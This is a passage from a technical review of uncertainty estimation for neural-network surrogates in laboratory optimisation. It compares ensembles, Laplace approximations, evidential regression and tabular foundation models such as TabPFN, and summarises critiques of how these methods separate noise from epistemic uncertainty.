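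For a linear model with Gaussian noise, this procedure draws exact samples from the posterior, as long as fresh random noise is also added to each member's training outcomes. This guarantee does not extend to ordinary neural networks. The scientist has to choose β, which largely determines the error bars far from the data. If g_k is flexible in the same way as p_k, it may keep cancelling the random function well beyond the measurements, which would make the error bars too narrow.

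### The Laplace approximation and its last-layer form

The Laplace approximation needs only one trained network. It approximates the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, whose width depends on how sharply the log posterior curves downwards there. Where the curvature is strong, a small change in the weights would spoil the fit, so the data determine those weights well. Jain and Bates write the inverse of the Gaussian's covariance matrix as the negative second derivative of the log posterior.

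For 35,000 weights, this matrix has about 1.2 billion entries. A common shortcut freezes every layer except the last. Let h(x) be the list of outputs from the last hidden layer, called features, so that the predicted mean is wᵀh(x). As a function of w, the negative log posterior is then, up to a constant,

Σᵢ (yᵢ − wᵀhᵢ)² / 2σᵢ² + wᵀw / 2λ

where hᵢ is the feature list of training example i, σᵢ² is its noise variance and λ is the prior variance of each weight. Differentiating twice gives the inverse covariance, and the variance of wᵀh(x) follows:

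C⁻¹ = Σᵢ hᵢhᵢᵀ / σᵢ² + I / λ

v(x) = h(x)ᵀ C h(x)

Here I is the identity matrix and v(x) is the epistemic variance. The total variance for a new reading is v(x) + σ²(x). With 128 features and a constant offset, C has only 16,641 entries. Once the features are frozen, the expression is quadratic in w, so the Gaussian is exact. For one reading and a single feature equal to 1, the formula reduces to the update rule in the first section, 1/v_new = 1/v + 1/s.

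Suppose a network has two features, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, and its ten training compounds all have the features (1, 0). Then C⁻¹ has 10/0.25 + 1 = 41 and 1 on its diagonal, so C has 0.024 and 1. A candidate with features (1, 0) gets an epistemic variance of 0.024, and one with features (0, 1) gets 1, the same as before any data. But the variance depends only on the features, so if the network gives an entirely new kind of compound the features (1, 0), its error bar is as narrow as for the ten measured compounds.

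The linearised Laplace approximation uses all the weights and replaces h(x) with the gradient of the prediction with respect to every weight. This also captures uncertainty about the earlier layers, but it needs much more memory. Like the last-layer form, it covers only networks close to one solution.

### Deep kernel learning

The last-layer formula describes a Gaussian process with the kernel λh(x)ᵀh(x′). Deep kernel learning uses a more flexible kernel on the features. If g(x) is the feature network, then

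k(x, x′) = k_base(g(x), g(x′))

where k_base is a standard kernel that falls with distance. Training adjusts the network and the kernel's settings together, usually to maximise the probability of the data under the Gaussian process. Two molecules with very different formulas can then count as neighbours if the network has learned that they behave alike. Far from the data in feature space, the variance returns to its prior level.

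The weights of g are single values, so the method omits uncertainty about the features. With few measurements, a flexible network can learn misleading distances and produce narrow error bars based on them. Li and colleagues also test infinitely wide Bayesian networks, which avoid learning features because they are equivalent to a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel. These networks have an exact posterior, but their measure of similarity can't adapt to the data.

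### The same four measurements with different error bars

A prior over weights is hard to relate to anything a scientist knows about alloys or enzymes, yet it has a large effect on the error bars. Li and colleagues showed this effect by fitting Bayesian networks to the same four data points with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Their baseline network had three hidden layers of 128 units, with prior and noise variances both set to 1, and they changed one choice at a time.

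- **Prior variance (0.1, 1 or 10):** A larger value widened the error bars between the points and kept a good fit at the points. With too small a value, the curve was too stiff and the uncertainty collapsed.
- **Depth:** More hidden layers increased the uncertainty significantly.
- **Width:** Wider layers also increased it, while narrow networks produced much flatter curves.
- **Noise variance (0.1, 1 or 10):** A larger value gave a poor fit, and the error bars hardly narrowed at the measured points.

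The prior variance of a network's output can depend strongly on the network's depth and the prior variance of its weights. Suppose a network has no constant offsets and uses rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise. If every weight has a prior variance of 1, inserting another hidden layer of 128 units multiplies the output's prior variance by 64. With three hidden layers, raising the weights' prior variance from 1 to 10 multiplies the output's prior variance by 10,000. Scaling the weights' prior variance down in proportion to the width removes much of this effect, but someone still has to choose the scale.

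For their optimisation experiments, Li and colleagues chose the two variances by training on 80% of the measurements and comparing nine combinations on the remaining 20%. Many of those experiments began with ten measurements, so at first only two were used for the comparison. Ensembles depend on similar choices, such as the size of the random starting weights and the strength of the penalty, though they aren't usually called a prior. A laboratory can at least refit its surrogate with a few different settings and check whether it suggests a different next experiment.

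### Fixing the noise before estimating the ignorance

All the methods above need a noise variance, and learning it at the same time as the mean can go wrong in the ways the previous section described. In *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Yi and Bessa (2026) add a third step to their separate mean and variance networks. They freeze the trained variance network and train a Bayesian network with the predicted noise in its likelihood, which gives an improved mean and the epistemic variance. The improved mean can go back to the variance network for another round, and the procedure keeps the round that gives the data the highest probability. In practice, one extra round was enough.

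The third step works with several of the methods above, and it helped mean-field inference most. On the concrete data, switching mean-field inference from learning the mean and noise jointly to cooperative training raised the average log-likelihood of new readings (higher is better) from −140.59 to −3.11. On the superconductor data, it rose from −980.85 to −3.60. On a small yacht dataset, however, joint training had the better log-likelihood with ensembles, dropout and Langevin sampling. Yi and Bessa attribute this to overfitted noise and report that joint training predicted the mean less accurately.

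Log-likelihood can't show whether a model has separated the two kinds of uncertainty correctly, so tests on data with known noise are more informative. The first such test used the simulated deforming materials from the previous section, with 50 to 1,000 training sequences of 100 time steps each. The table compares the calibration error of epistemic uncertainty (lower is better) for joint and cooperative training, both with Langevin sampling.

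| Training sequences | Joint training | Cooperative training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.176 | 0.135 |
| 100 | 0.116 | 0.078 |
| 400 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.020 |

The gain is therefore largest when data are scarce. The Gamma loss for the squared residuals also helped: with 50 sequences, the distance between the estimated and true noise was 0.021, compared with 0.043 when the same procedure used the β-weighted loss. On one consumer graphics card, the procedure took 230 seconds for 1,000 sequences with one round and 378 with two, compared with about 100 for joint training.

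The second test used photographs of faces that several people had labelled, so the spread of the labels measures the noise. Cooperative training again estimated the noise better, with a distance of 13.5 from the truth against 20.4 for joint training. But its 95% intervals covered only 55% of cases, so separating noise from epistemic uncertainty more accurately doesn't guarantee that either estimate is large enough.

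The results under distribution shift are also mixed. In one image task in Yi's thesis, the test set included values outside the training range. Cooperative training with Langevin sampling covered 76% of the true values, closer to the 90% target than a deep ensemble's 59%, but its average error was 41, compared with 14 for the ensemble. Yi describes the predicted noise as stable outside the training range, but in the later conference paper both the noise and epistemic terms rose under shift, although only the epistemic term should have. A scientist could therefore still mistake unfamiliar inputs for noisy ones. *Single- to multi-fidelity history-dependent learning with uncertainty quantification and disentanglement* (2025) extends the same three steps to recurrent networks, which process sequences, to model materials whose response depends on past deformation.

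### Ensembles of quantile regressors

Ansari and colleagues estimate both noise and ignorance by training several quantile networks, each on a random subset of the data. The distance between a network's lower and upper quantiles represents the noise, and the disagreement between networks represents the ignorance.

Noise can also be mistaken for ignorance, the reverse of what happened with their simulated robot arm, described earlier. They built a test function with two inputs and two outputs, removed the data from two regions and added random noise in two others. The epistemic map should have marked only the two empty regions, but it marked all four. Each network had seen so few points in the noisy regions that it fitted the noise, and the networks disagreed because they had fitted different points.

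Ansari and colleagues respond by collecting more data before deciding which kind of uncertainty they have:

1. Put the two uncertainty maps on a common scale and add them together.
2. Multiply the combined maps of the different outputs, so that only regions uncertain for all of them remain.
3. Collect new data in those regions and retrain the ensemble.
4. Repeat, then compare the final map with the first.

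The uncertainty was epistemic in regions that disappear and is aleatoric in those that remain. The method worked on both simulated problems, though the evidence is only maps, with no numerical score. It also uses measurements on noisy regions, which a laboratory hopes to avoid, and step 2 would miss a region where only one output is uncertain. Taking a few replicates at one condition in each region would check the noise first with fewer measurements.

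The table below compares the resources each method needs. M is the number of networks in an ensemble, often 5, and S is the number of weight samples or random passes, often 50.

| Method | Training runs | Forward passes per prediction | Source of the epistemic spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 1 very long run | S | Weights sampled from the posterior |
| Langevin dynamics | 1 | S | Snapshots from noisy training |
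| Mean-field inference | 1 | S | An independent bell curve for each weight |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | S | Random removal of units |
| Deep ensemble | M | M | Random starts and data order |
| Bootstrap ensemble | M | M | Resampled data and random starts |
| Randomised priors | M | 2M | A fixed random function in each member |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1 | 1 | Formula for the last layer's weights |
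| Deep kernel learning | 1 | 1, plus a Gaussian process calculation | Distance from the data in learned features |
| Cooperative training with Langevin sampling | 3, or 5 with a second round | S + 1 | Posterior snapshots with the noise held fixed |
| Quantile ensemble | M per round of data | M | Random starts and subsets of the data |

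## Estimates from a single forward pass

Ranking a million candidates takes five million forward passes with an ensemble of five networks, and fifty million if fifty sets of weights are drawn for each candidate. A single network that output its epistemic uncertainty along with its prediction would need only one million. Such a network is hard to train because each row of data has an input and a reading, but no correct value for the model's uncertainty.

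### Four outputs and two variances

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, proposed a network with four outputs, γ, ν, α and β. Together they define a normal-inverse-gamma distribution, which is a distribution over the true value μ and the noise variance σ² at the same time:

μ ~ N(γ, σ²/ν)

σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

The prediction is γ. The output ν acts like a count of imaginary measurements of this particular candidate, since the average of ν readings has variance σ²/ν. A large ν therefore means little doubt about the true value. The two kinds of uncertainty follow directly:

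aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

Nobody observes μ or σ², so the training loss averages over them. The reading y then follows a Student-t distribution, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails. Its centre is γ, its squared width is β(1 + ν)/(να), and it has 2α degrees of freedom (the fewer, the heavier the tails). The full loss for one example is

L = −log St(y; γ, β(1 + ν)/(να), 2α) + λ |y − γ| (2ν + α)

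The last term is a regulariser that penalises large values of ν and α in proportion to the size of the error, and λ sets its strength. Amini and colleagues found that the network was overconfident with λ = 0 and that its uncertainty was inflated when λ was too high.

The evidential network matched or beat dropout and ensembles of five networks in log-likelihood on each of nine standard datasets. It took about 0.9 milliseconds per prediction, while the other methods took 3 to 4. But log-likelihood depends on the total spread of the predicted readings, not on how the network divides that spread between noise and ignorance, so these results don't test whether the division is correct.

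### Many splits fit the same data

The Student-t distribution depends on ν and β only through the expression β(1 + ν)/ν. Any two settings with the same value of this expression fit the data equally well, even if they divide the variance very differently. The table shows four such settings with α = 2.

| ν | β | β(1 + ν)/ν | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.80 | 2 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
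| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.18 | 1.82 |

The data determine the total variance, which is 2, but no reading could favour one row over the other. A scientist who trusted the top row would buy a better instrument, while one who trusted the bottom row would run more experiments.

The regulariser does favour the bottom row, but because it gets smaller as ν falls, which is unrelated to noise or ignorance. That row therefore has the lowest loss of the four, and an even smaller ν would lower the loss further. At the minimum, almost all the variance counts as epistemic.

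Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, described this problem and investigated why the method gives sensible results anyway. They trained 50 networks on 1,000 points from the curve y = x³ between −4 and 4, with a noise standard deviation of 3. As Amini and colleagues had found, the epistemic output was large outside that range. Meinert and colleagues traced this to how training proceeds. The regulariser pushes ν down in proportion to the current error, so ν ends up smallest where the network was slow to fit the data. The first few passes through the data largely determine how small it gets. On this curve the early errors are largest at the two ends, where the outcomes reach ±64, and the low ν there probably carries over into the region beyond.

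The same networks underestimated the noise. Their aleatoric standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, while the true value was 3 everywhere. The width of the Student-t distribution was about right, so the epistemic term included the missing noise.

Meinert and colleagues suggest using that width as the noise estimate and 1/√ν as a relative measure of ignorance. They also divide the error in the regulariser by the width, so that noisy readings lower ν less. On test data where the noise variance jumped a hundredfold halfway along, this kept more of the noise out of the epistemic estimate. They still regard the method as a heuristic whose values are meaningful only relative to each other.

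### Whether another loss could fix the split

Evidential networks for classification, which predict a category instead of a number, have a related problem. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), Bengs and colleagues required that the epistemic uncertainty of such networks fall as the dataset grows and vanish with unlimited data. They showed that minimising a loss does not reliably meet these requirements.

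The regression loss averages the predicted distributions of readings and then scores the average, so any two weightings of those distributions with the same average get the same score. Most classification losses score each possible distribution and then average the scores. That average is lowest when the network puts all the weight on the single best-scoring distribution, which means zero epistemic uncertainty however little data there is. A penalty can prevent this, but its strength then determines how much uncertainty remains.

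Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extended the criticism to regression, classification and counts together. They compared the epistemic output with how much an ordinary network's prediction would vary if it were trained on fresh datasets of the same size. The bootstrap ensembles in the previous section approximate this variation by resampling. Evidential networks did not reproduce it in any of the three settings.

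### Ranking candidates by evidential uncertainty

Defenders of the method mostly don't dispute this, but they argue that many tasks need only a ranking. To choose which compounds to measure next, it may be enough to give less familiar ones higher uncertainty scores. According to *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024), Soleimany and colleagues used evidential regression in 2021 to train a predictor of molecular properties with fewer samples and to guide a virtual screen for antibiotics.

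Wang (2026), in *ELECTRIC*, uses an evidential network to reconstruct CT scans, trusting the network's proposed image less wherever its epistemic output is high. Wang treats that output as a useful stand-in for reliability that must be checked against actual errors, not as an exact posterior. In simulations on scans from held-out patients, the output did predict the errors. The reconstructions were at least as good as those made with a carefully tuned fixed level of trust, and they degraded much less when the overall level of trust was set badly.

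The ranking argument is reasonable within its scope, but it doesn't cover most Bayesian optimisation. An acquisition function typically adds a multiple of the uncertainty to the predicted value, so doubling every error bar can change which candidate is chosen. Noise can also distort the ranking itself. If nearly all the variance ends up in the epistemic term, materials A and B from the first section get about the same score, which gives no reason to measure B rather than A.

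The network also stops learning from examples where its predicted uncertainty is high, because *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) shows that the gradient shrinks to zero for them. Adding a term to the loss fixed this in the paper's experiments. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021) surveys variants that use other distributions, but changing the distribution doesn't by itself add the missing information about ignorance.

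### Distances and flows

Other single-network methods, such as deep kernel learning, rely on distance in the network's learned features. Two methods from 2020, both cited in *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (2024), constrain training so that different inputs tend to get different features. The aim is to keep unfamiliar compounds from looking familiar. Normalizing flows address the noise instead. A flow passes a bell curve through a chain of reversible transformations, which can give it skew or several peaks. Because each step is reversible, the probability density of any reading is easy to calculate. That density describes variation in the outcomes but does not measure ignorance, so Van Katwyk and Bergen (2025) train a flow for the noise and then a separate predictor, such as an ensemble or a dropout network, for the epistemic part in *HybridFlow*.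 They report better-calibrated uncertainty than earlier combined methods on several tasks, including emulating ice sheets, but the epistemic part still needs several passes.

### Training on simulated datasets

A prior-data fitted network needs no training in the laboratory at all. Müller and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021, and the best-known example is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. Its developers train it once, like this:

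1. Draw a random rule that links inputs to outcomes, from a chosen prior over rules.
2. Use the rule to generate a table of data, including noise.
3. Hide the outcome in one row, and let the network predict a distribution for it from that row's inputs and the rest of the table.
4. Adjust the weights to make the hidden outcome more probable, then start again with a new rule.

The network is a transformer, the architecture behind large language models, so it can take a whole table as input. A scientist supplies the laboratory's measurements and a description of a new candidate, and one forward pass returns a predictive distribution without changing the network's weights. TabPFN-3 gives a probability for each of 5,000 ranges of the outcome, and a similar model, TabICLv2, gives 999 quantiles. Both can therefore represent skewed or two-peaked distributions.

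This procedure approximates Bayesian inference. Among all the simulated tables that match the laboratory's, the hidden outcome varies because different rules could have produced the same table and because each rule adds noise. The loss is lowest when the network's distribution includes both sources of variation and is exactly the posterior prediction under the chosen prior. But this distribution does not by itself separate the two sources. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a Gaussian process, which has a separate noise variance.

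### Recovering the split with imaginary readings

Martingale sampling is an attempt to separate epistemic uncertainty from noise using only the network's predictions. The scientist draws a simulated reading from the network's predictive distribution, adds it to the table, and gets a new prediction. After many additions, the predicted mean settles. Repeating this from the original table gives a different final mean each time. The variance of those final means is the epistemic uncertainty, and the spread left in each final distribution is the noise.

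Material B from the first section shows why this can work. Its epistemic variance is 2.67 and its noise variance is 1.36, so an imaginary reading has a variance of 4.03. The Gaussian update moves the predicted mean about two thirds of the way towards that reading, which gives the mean a variance of 1.77 across repeated runs. Further readings raise this variance to 2.67, the original epistemic variance. The runs give the laboratory no new information about B, only a measure of how far the model's prediction could still move.

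Nagler and Rügamer, and separately Ng and colleagues, applied this idea to prior-data fitted networks in 2025. The method loses much of the speed of a single forward pass, since generating a hundred imaginary readings fifty times takes 5,000 predictions. The imaginary data must also leave the prediction unchanged on average (the martingale property), because any drift distorts the estimate.

### How good the total uncertainty is

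Johnson and colleagues compared TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes, using default settings for both. They scored each 95% interval by its width plus 40 times the distance by which it missed the outcome, so a low score requires intervals that are narrow and rarely miss. The table gives the median scores over 20 runs for some of their problems, scaled by the spread of the outcomes. The buckling problem and two standard test functions, Griewank and Rosenbrock, had very little noise.

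| Problem | Inputs | Measurements | Gaussian process | TabPFN v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griewank | 10 | 100 | 0.11 | 2.46 |
| Rosenbrock | 10 | 400 | 1.59 | 0.50 |
| Buckling | 4 | 40 | 1.57 | 0.66 |
| Buckling | 4 | 160 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Elevators | 18 | 720 | 1.69 | 1.33 |
| Pumadyn | 32 | 1,280 | 0.95 | 1.14 |

The Gaussian process did extremely well when its default kernel suited the function, as on Griewank. The default kernel didn't suit Rosenbrock, and changing it improved the result considerably. On the buckling problem with 40 measurements, which most resembles the start of a laboratory search, the Gaussian process had less than half of TabPFN's prediction error. But its intervals were far too narrow, and penalties for misses made up almost all of its score. TabPFN's intervals were wide and rarely missed by much.

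TabPFN was also much faster than the Gaussian process on large problems. With 1,600 measurements and 40 inputs, TabPFN took 5 seconds on a graphics card or 2 minutes on an ordinary processor, while the Gaussian process took 14 minutes. On small problems, the times were similar.

Results were worse when the noise was less regular. In *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, Park, Park and Chang (2026) gave TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 a context of 1,536 labelled rows and measured how often each model's 95% regions contained the outcome. Over nine simulated problems, coverage averaged 91% for TabPFN-3 (range 88% to 95%) and 94% for TabICLv2 (range 93% to 98%). On real data about scientific journals, coverage was 91.5% for TabPFN-3 and 92.9% for TabICLv2.

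At 88% coverage, 12% of outcomes fall outside the region, more than twice the stated 5%. TabPFN-3's four lowest figures all came from problems that mix precise readings with much noisier ones, as a laboratory would see if a synthesis occasionally went wrong. Reserving two thirds of the rows for a conformal correction (explained in a later section) brought the average coverage close to 95%, mostly by widening the regions.

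### How close the network comes to Bayesian inference

Coverage may be poor because the network approximates its Bayesian target badly, or because the target itself is wrong when the laboratory's problem is unlike the simulated ones. Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, tested the approximation on a prior simple enough to allow a reference answer. They trained a TabICL model on classification tasks whose rules were small random neural networks, then sampled the true posterior with 24 long runs per task. The sampled posterior predicted slightly better than the model, mostly because of a few unusual inputs.

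The real priors are too complicated for such a reference, so Hülskamp and colleagues compared independently trained copies of the same model. As they added simulated training data, the copies' disagreement about the most likely category fell quickly and then levelled off. For a small TabICLv2, going beyond about 10,000 simulated datasets lowered disagreement only from 9.1% to 7.6% of predictions. Increasing the model's size also reduced it only slowly. Averaging several copies consistently improved the predictions. In one benchmark, the average of eight full-size copies beat the typical copy on all 38 classification and all 13 regression datasets.

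However, the copies' disagreement shows where they approximate the posterior prediction poorly, not the epistemic uncertainty a laboratory needs. They all approximate the same prediction, so perfect copies would agree completely, even about a candidate for which the data provide almost no information. A mismatch between simulated and real problems can add to the disagreement, but the size of that mismatch for real data is unknown.

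### Asking about a candidate changes the prediction

Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, found a problem that would remain even if the approximation were perfect. In training, the same random rule generates both the inputs and the outcomes in every row. The network therefore learns to use the query row's inputs as evidence about which rule generated the data.

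Suppose a laboratory's table fits two rules equally well. Under rule 1, candidates like the new one are rare (density 0.1) and would yield 40%. Under rule 2, they are common (density 0.9) and would yield 80%. If the candidate's inputs don't count as evidence about which rule is true, the prediction is 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 points because the rule is unknown. The network instead treats the inputs as evidence, weights the rules 0.1 and 0.9, and predicts 76% with a standard deviation of 12 points. Its prediction is higher and more certain, although nobody has run a new experiment.

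In general, the probability density of an outcome y changes by

Cov(p(y | x), p(x)) / average of p(x)

where the covariance and the average run over the rules that are still plausible. The change is zero if the prior is separable, meaning that it draws the process generating the inputs independently of the rule for the outcomes. Kobialka and colleagues proved that common priors aren't separable. Many of them generate inputs and outcomes from one random causal network, and mixing several types of generator, as TabPFN's developers did, usually breaks separability too.

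Using the clue is correct when candidates arrive at random from the same source as the rest of the table. When an optimiser chooses the candidates, their inputs provide no new information about the material. The earlier rows have the same problem because the optimiser chose them too, so removing only the new candidate's influence doesn't fix the prediction. The effect shrinks as the table grows, but only for typical inputs, whereas a laboratory search starts with few rows and is often for unusual candidates.

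Martingale sampling is also affected, because someone has to choose the inputs for each imaginary reading. Kobialka and colleagues found substantial drift even in a simple example with exactly computed Bayesian predictions and no network. A failed martingale check therefore doesn't prove that a network is a poor approximation.

Kobialka and colleagues derived the result for optimisers but didn't run an optimiser. It is also unknown whether the effect helps or harms the full-size models in practice, because measuring it would require retraining them on a separable prior. Kobialka and colleagues suggest building one by drawing two independent causal networks, one for the inputs and one for the outcomes. Several groups already use prior-data fitted networks as surrogates in Bayesian optimisation, and a later section covers their results.

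## Whether the two estimates measure what their names say

Most of these methods estimate a noise variance and an epistemic variance for each candidate, and a laboratory that acts on a mislabelled estimate can waste a lot of money. Evidential regression is an obvious case of mislabelling, because its loss doesn't determine how to divide the uncertainty between the two variances. But critics have found that deep ensembles and Bayesian networks also mislabel uncertainty, and better training only partly fixes the problem.

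### How an error in the mean becomes predicted noise

Suppose a network predicts the mean m for a candidate whose true value is f, and training no longer changes m. A reading is y = f + ε, where the noise ε averages zero and has variance s. Over many readings, the average squared residual is

average of (y − m)² = (f − m)² + s

because the cross term, 2(f − m)ε, averages to zero. As the gradient of the Gaussian loss showed earlier, the best-fitting noise variance v equals this average:

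v = s + (f − m)²

The best-fitting variance is the true noise variance plus the squared error of the mean. If the noise variance is 0.01 and the mean is off by 0.5, the network learns a variance of 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. The noise appears to have a standard deviation of 0.51, when it is really 0.1. This assumes that there are enough readings to average over and that the variance output is flexible enough to follow the error. With few readings, a large network may fit them almost exactly and predict too little noise.

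Averaging several networks doesn't correct the mistake. Suppose three networks predict means that are too high by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and each learns the variance that best fits its own mean. The average predicted noise variance is then 0.29, and the variance of the three means is 0.03, so ignorance appears to account for less than a tenth of the total variance. But the ensemble's average prediction is off by 0.5, so ignorance actually accounts for 0.25 of its expected squared error of 0.26. The total error bar is only slightly too wide, so a scientist who checked only whether it covered new readings wouldn't notice the mistake.

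Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, raise this objection to the standard ways of splitting the variance. They note that a warm-up and the β-weighted loss help only by making the mean more accurate, since neither changes the best-fitting variance for a given mean. They also blame regularisation, which makes every network smoother. This reduces the disagreement between the networks but can move them all away from the true curve in the same direction. A stronger penalty can therefore lower the epistemic estimate while increasing the error it should reflect.

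Their main example is a simulated curve with one input x between 0 and 1:

y = sin(1 / (5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise, where the noise has standard deviation x²

Below x = 0.4, the curve oscillates more than seven times and the data have very little noise, but only about 18% of the training inputs fall there. Above 0.4, the curve is smooth and the data are much noisier. A good method should therefore predict little noise and high epistemic uncertainty below 0.4. Instead, an ensemble of ten networks failed to fit the curve there, predicted far too much noise and gave a low epistemic variance. Increasing the training set from 50 to 500 points lowered the epistemic variance further, but the networks still hadn't learned the difficult part of the curve, and the ensemble still counted its errors as noise.

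### What disagreement between networks leaves out

Jiménez and colleagues list five sources of epistemic uncertainty. Four correspond to those that Haußmann and colleagues distinguished. The fifth is estimation bias, the consistent error that regularisation and limited data cause even when some setting of the weights would fit the true relation.

| Source | What it means | Included in a deep ensemble's spread? |
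|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | No setting of the weights matches the true relation | No |
| Estimation bias | Training misses the best available setting in a consistent direction | No |
| Data uncertainty | A different sample of measurements would give a different network | No |
| Procedural uncertainty | A different random start or data order would give a different network | Yes |
| Distributional uncertainty | The network has to predict under conditions unlike those in training | Only if the networks happen to disagree there |

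The distinction between data and procedural uncertainty follows Huang, Lam and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks*. To measure both, Jiménez and colleagues train many networks on fresh datasets and call the resulting spread of predictions a reference distribution. For the simulated curve, they drew 20 datasets and trained ten networks with different random starts on each. The law of total variance then gives

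total variance = average variance within a dataset + variance of the datasets' average predictions

The first term is the procedural part and the second is the data part. Even this reference leaves out bias, because it measures only how much the 200 networks vary around their own average.

The table gives results for 100 training points, averaged over the test inputs. The paper reports the bias itself, but variance is in squared units, so the last column gives the square of the average bias to make the two comparable.

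| Method | Epistemic variance | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distribution | 0.041 | 0.007 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.022 |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 0.006 | 0.016 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.072 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.038 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.079 | 0.016 |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.032 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.018 |

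The deep ensemble's epistemic variance is about a sixth of the reference value, and its squared bias is three times its epistemic variance. The bootstrap ensemble does no better, even though resampling is supposed to include the part of epistemic variance that comes from the training data, possibly because it can only reuse points the laboratory already has.

Jiménez and colleagues attribute the ensemble's shortfall to its omission of the data part. That probably doesn't explain all of the shortfall, because they also found that the procedural part was larger than the data part at almost every input. An ensemble that measured the procedural part correctly should therefore have produced more than a sixth of the reference value.

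The advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds is sensible for the first five methods but not for the Laplace approximation or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which both gave epistemic variances at least 50 times the reference. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also predicted, on average, about nine times more noise than the true maximum, so it had clearly failed to fit the data. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how the method performs when run well.

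Jiménez and colleagues found similar problems in real data on New York taxi trips. They divided about 1.2 million trips into 100 datasets and trained five networks on each. A laboratory with a hundred measurements can't do this, but it could build a reference distribution from a simulation of a similar problem and use it to see which sources of uncertainty its surrogate misses.

Jain and Bates give a statistical defense of ensembles. They measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information, which is how much learning the model's true parameters would reduce uncertainty about an outcome, on average. They prove that a bootstrap estimate approaches the Bayesian value as the amount of data grows. In the experiments described earlier, training randomness made up most of the bootstrap estimate, and a deep ensemble's ranking of test cases by this component nearly matched the bootstrap's (rank correlations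 of 0.94 to 0.97).

However, the proof assumes that the model can represent the true relation with exactly one setting of its weights. If training always found that setting, the random start would make no difference, and all the variation would come from the data. In the experiments, most of the variation came from the random start, so the networks were far from the situation the proof describes. The proof therefore doesn't explain why ensembles work as well as they do.

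### Ignorance that more of the same data can't reduce

Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call it the reducible part of uncertainty and call aleatoric uncertainty the irreducible part. Young proves that this definition can contradict mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty.

The proof uses an example with two regions, which we can put in laboratory terms. Suppose a coating either has a hidden weakness or doesn't, with equal probability. At room temperature, samples pass a stress test half the time by chance, whether or not the coating has the weakness. At 500 °C, a weak coating always fails and a sound one always passes. All existing data come from tests at room temperature, and the laboratory wants to predict the result at 500 °C.

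The uncertainty about that result is log 2, or 0.693 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). All of it is epistemic by the usual measure, because anyone who knew about the weakness could predict the result exactly. But a million more tests at room temperature would not change it, while a single test at 500 °C would reduce it to zero.

The textbook definition has no place for this uncertainty. More training data can't reduce it, so it can't be epistemic. It can't be aleatoric either, since no randomness remains once the weakness is known. Young therefore divides uncertainty into three kinds:

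- **Aleatoric:** It remains even when the true relation is known.
- **Sample-reducible epistemic:** More data from the same source can reduce it.
- **Mechanism-reducible epistemic:** Only data from a different source can reduce it.

The argument still works if the hot test is noisy. Suppose it gives the wrong result 10% of the time. The 0.693 nats then consist of 0.325 aleatoric and 0.368 epistemic. One hot test lowers the epistemic part to about 0.146 on average, and further hot tests shrink it roughly exponentially. Room-temperature tests still don't reduce it.

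The result holds only if the room-temperature data contain no information about the weakness, but real data usually contain a little. A coating's behaviour at 300 °C may give some indication of its behaviour at 500 °C, and an old dataset may include a few hot tests. Young shows that the change is gradual. If one test in a thousand is hot, collecting more of the same data will eventually settle the question, but there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 tests is hot.

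More of the same data can even increase the epistemic part. Young gives an example with two Gaussian processes that behave identically for inputs between −3 and 3 but differ in amplitude outside that range. As the number of measurements inside the range rose from 2 to 32, the average epistemic uncertainty at an input of 4 rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 nats. The new data made each process's prediction more precise, which made the two predictions easier to tell apart, so a larger part of the remaining uncertainty was about which process was correct. The total uncertainty can't rise on average, so the rest of it fell as the epistemic part grew.

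Young thinks these results undermine the use of epistemic estimates in Bayesian optimisation. The problem is smaller when the laboratory can make and test the candidate itself, because that test provides the data from elsewhere that the example requires. It is more serious when a direct test is impossible or very slow. For example, a laboratory may want to predict whether a coating will last ten years, but only have time for one-week tests. A large epistemic variance would suggest running more of these tests, even if no number of them could settle the question.

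Young also proposes a test for this situation. If more data from the usual source significantly lower the epistemic uncertainty, the source contains relevant information. The test was correct in all 20 simulated runs, 10 with an informative source and 10 without. If the uncertainty doesn't fall significantly, however, the test is inconclusive, because the improvement may just be slow. The test also needs an accurate estimate of epistemic uncertainty, which is available when the prior is known but rarely for a real material.

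### When training determines the disagreement

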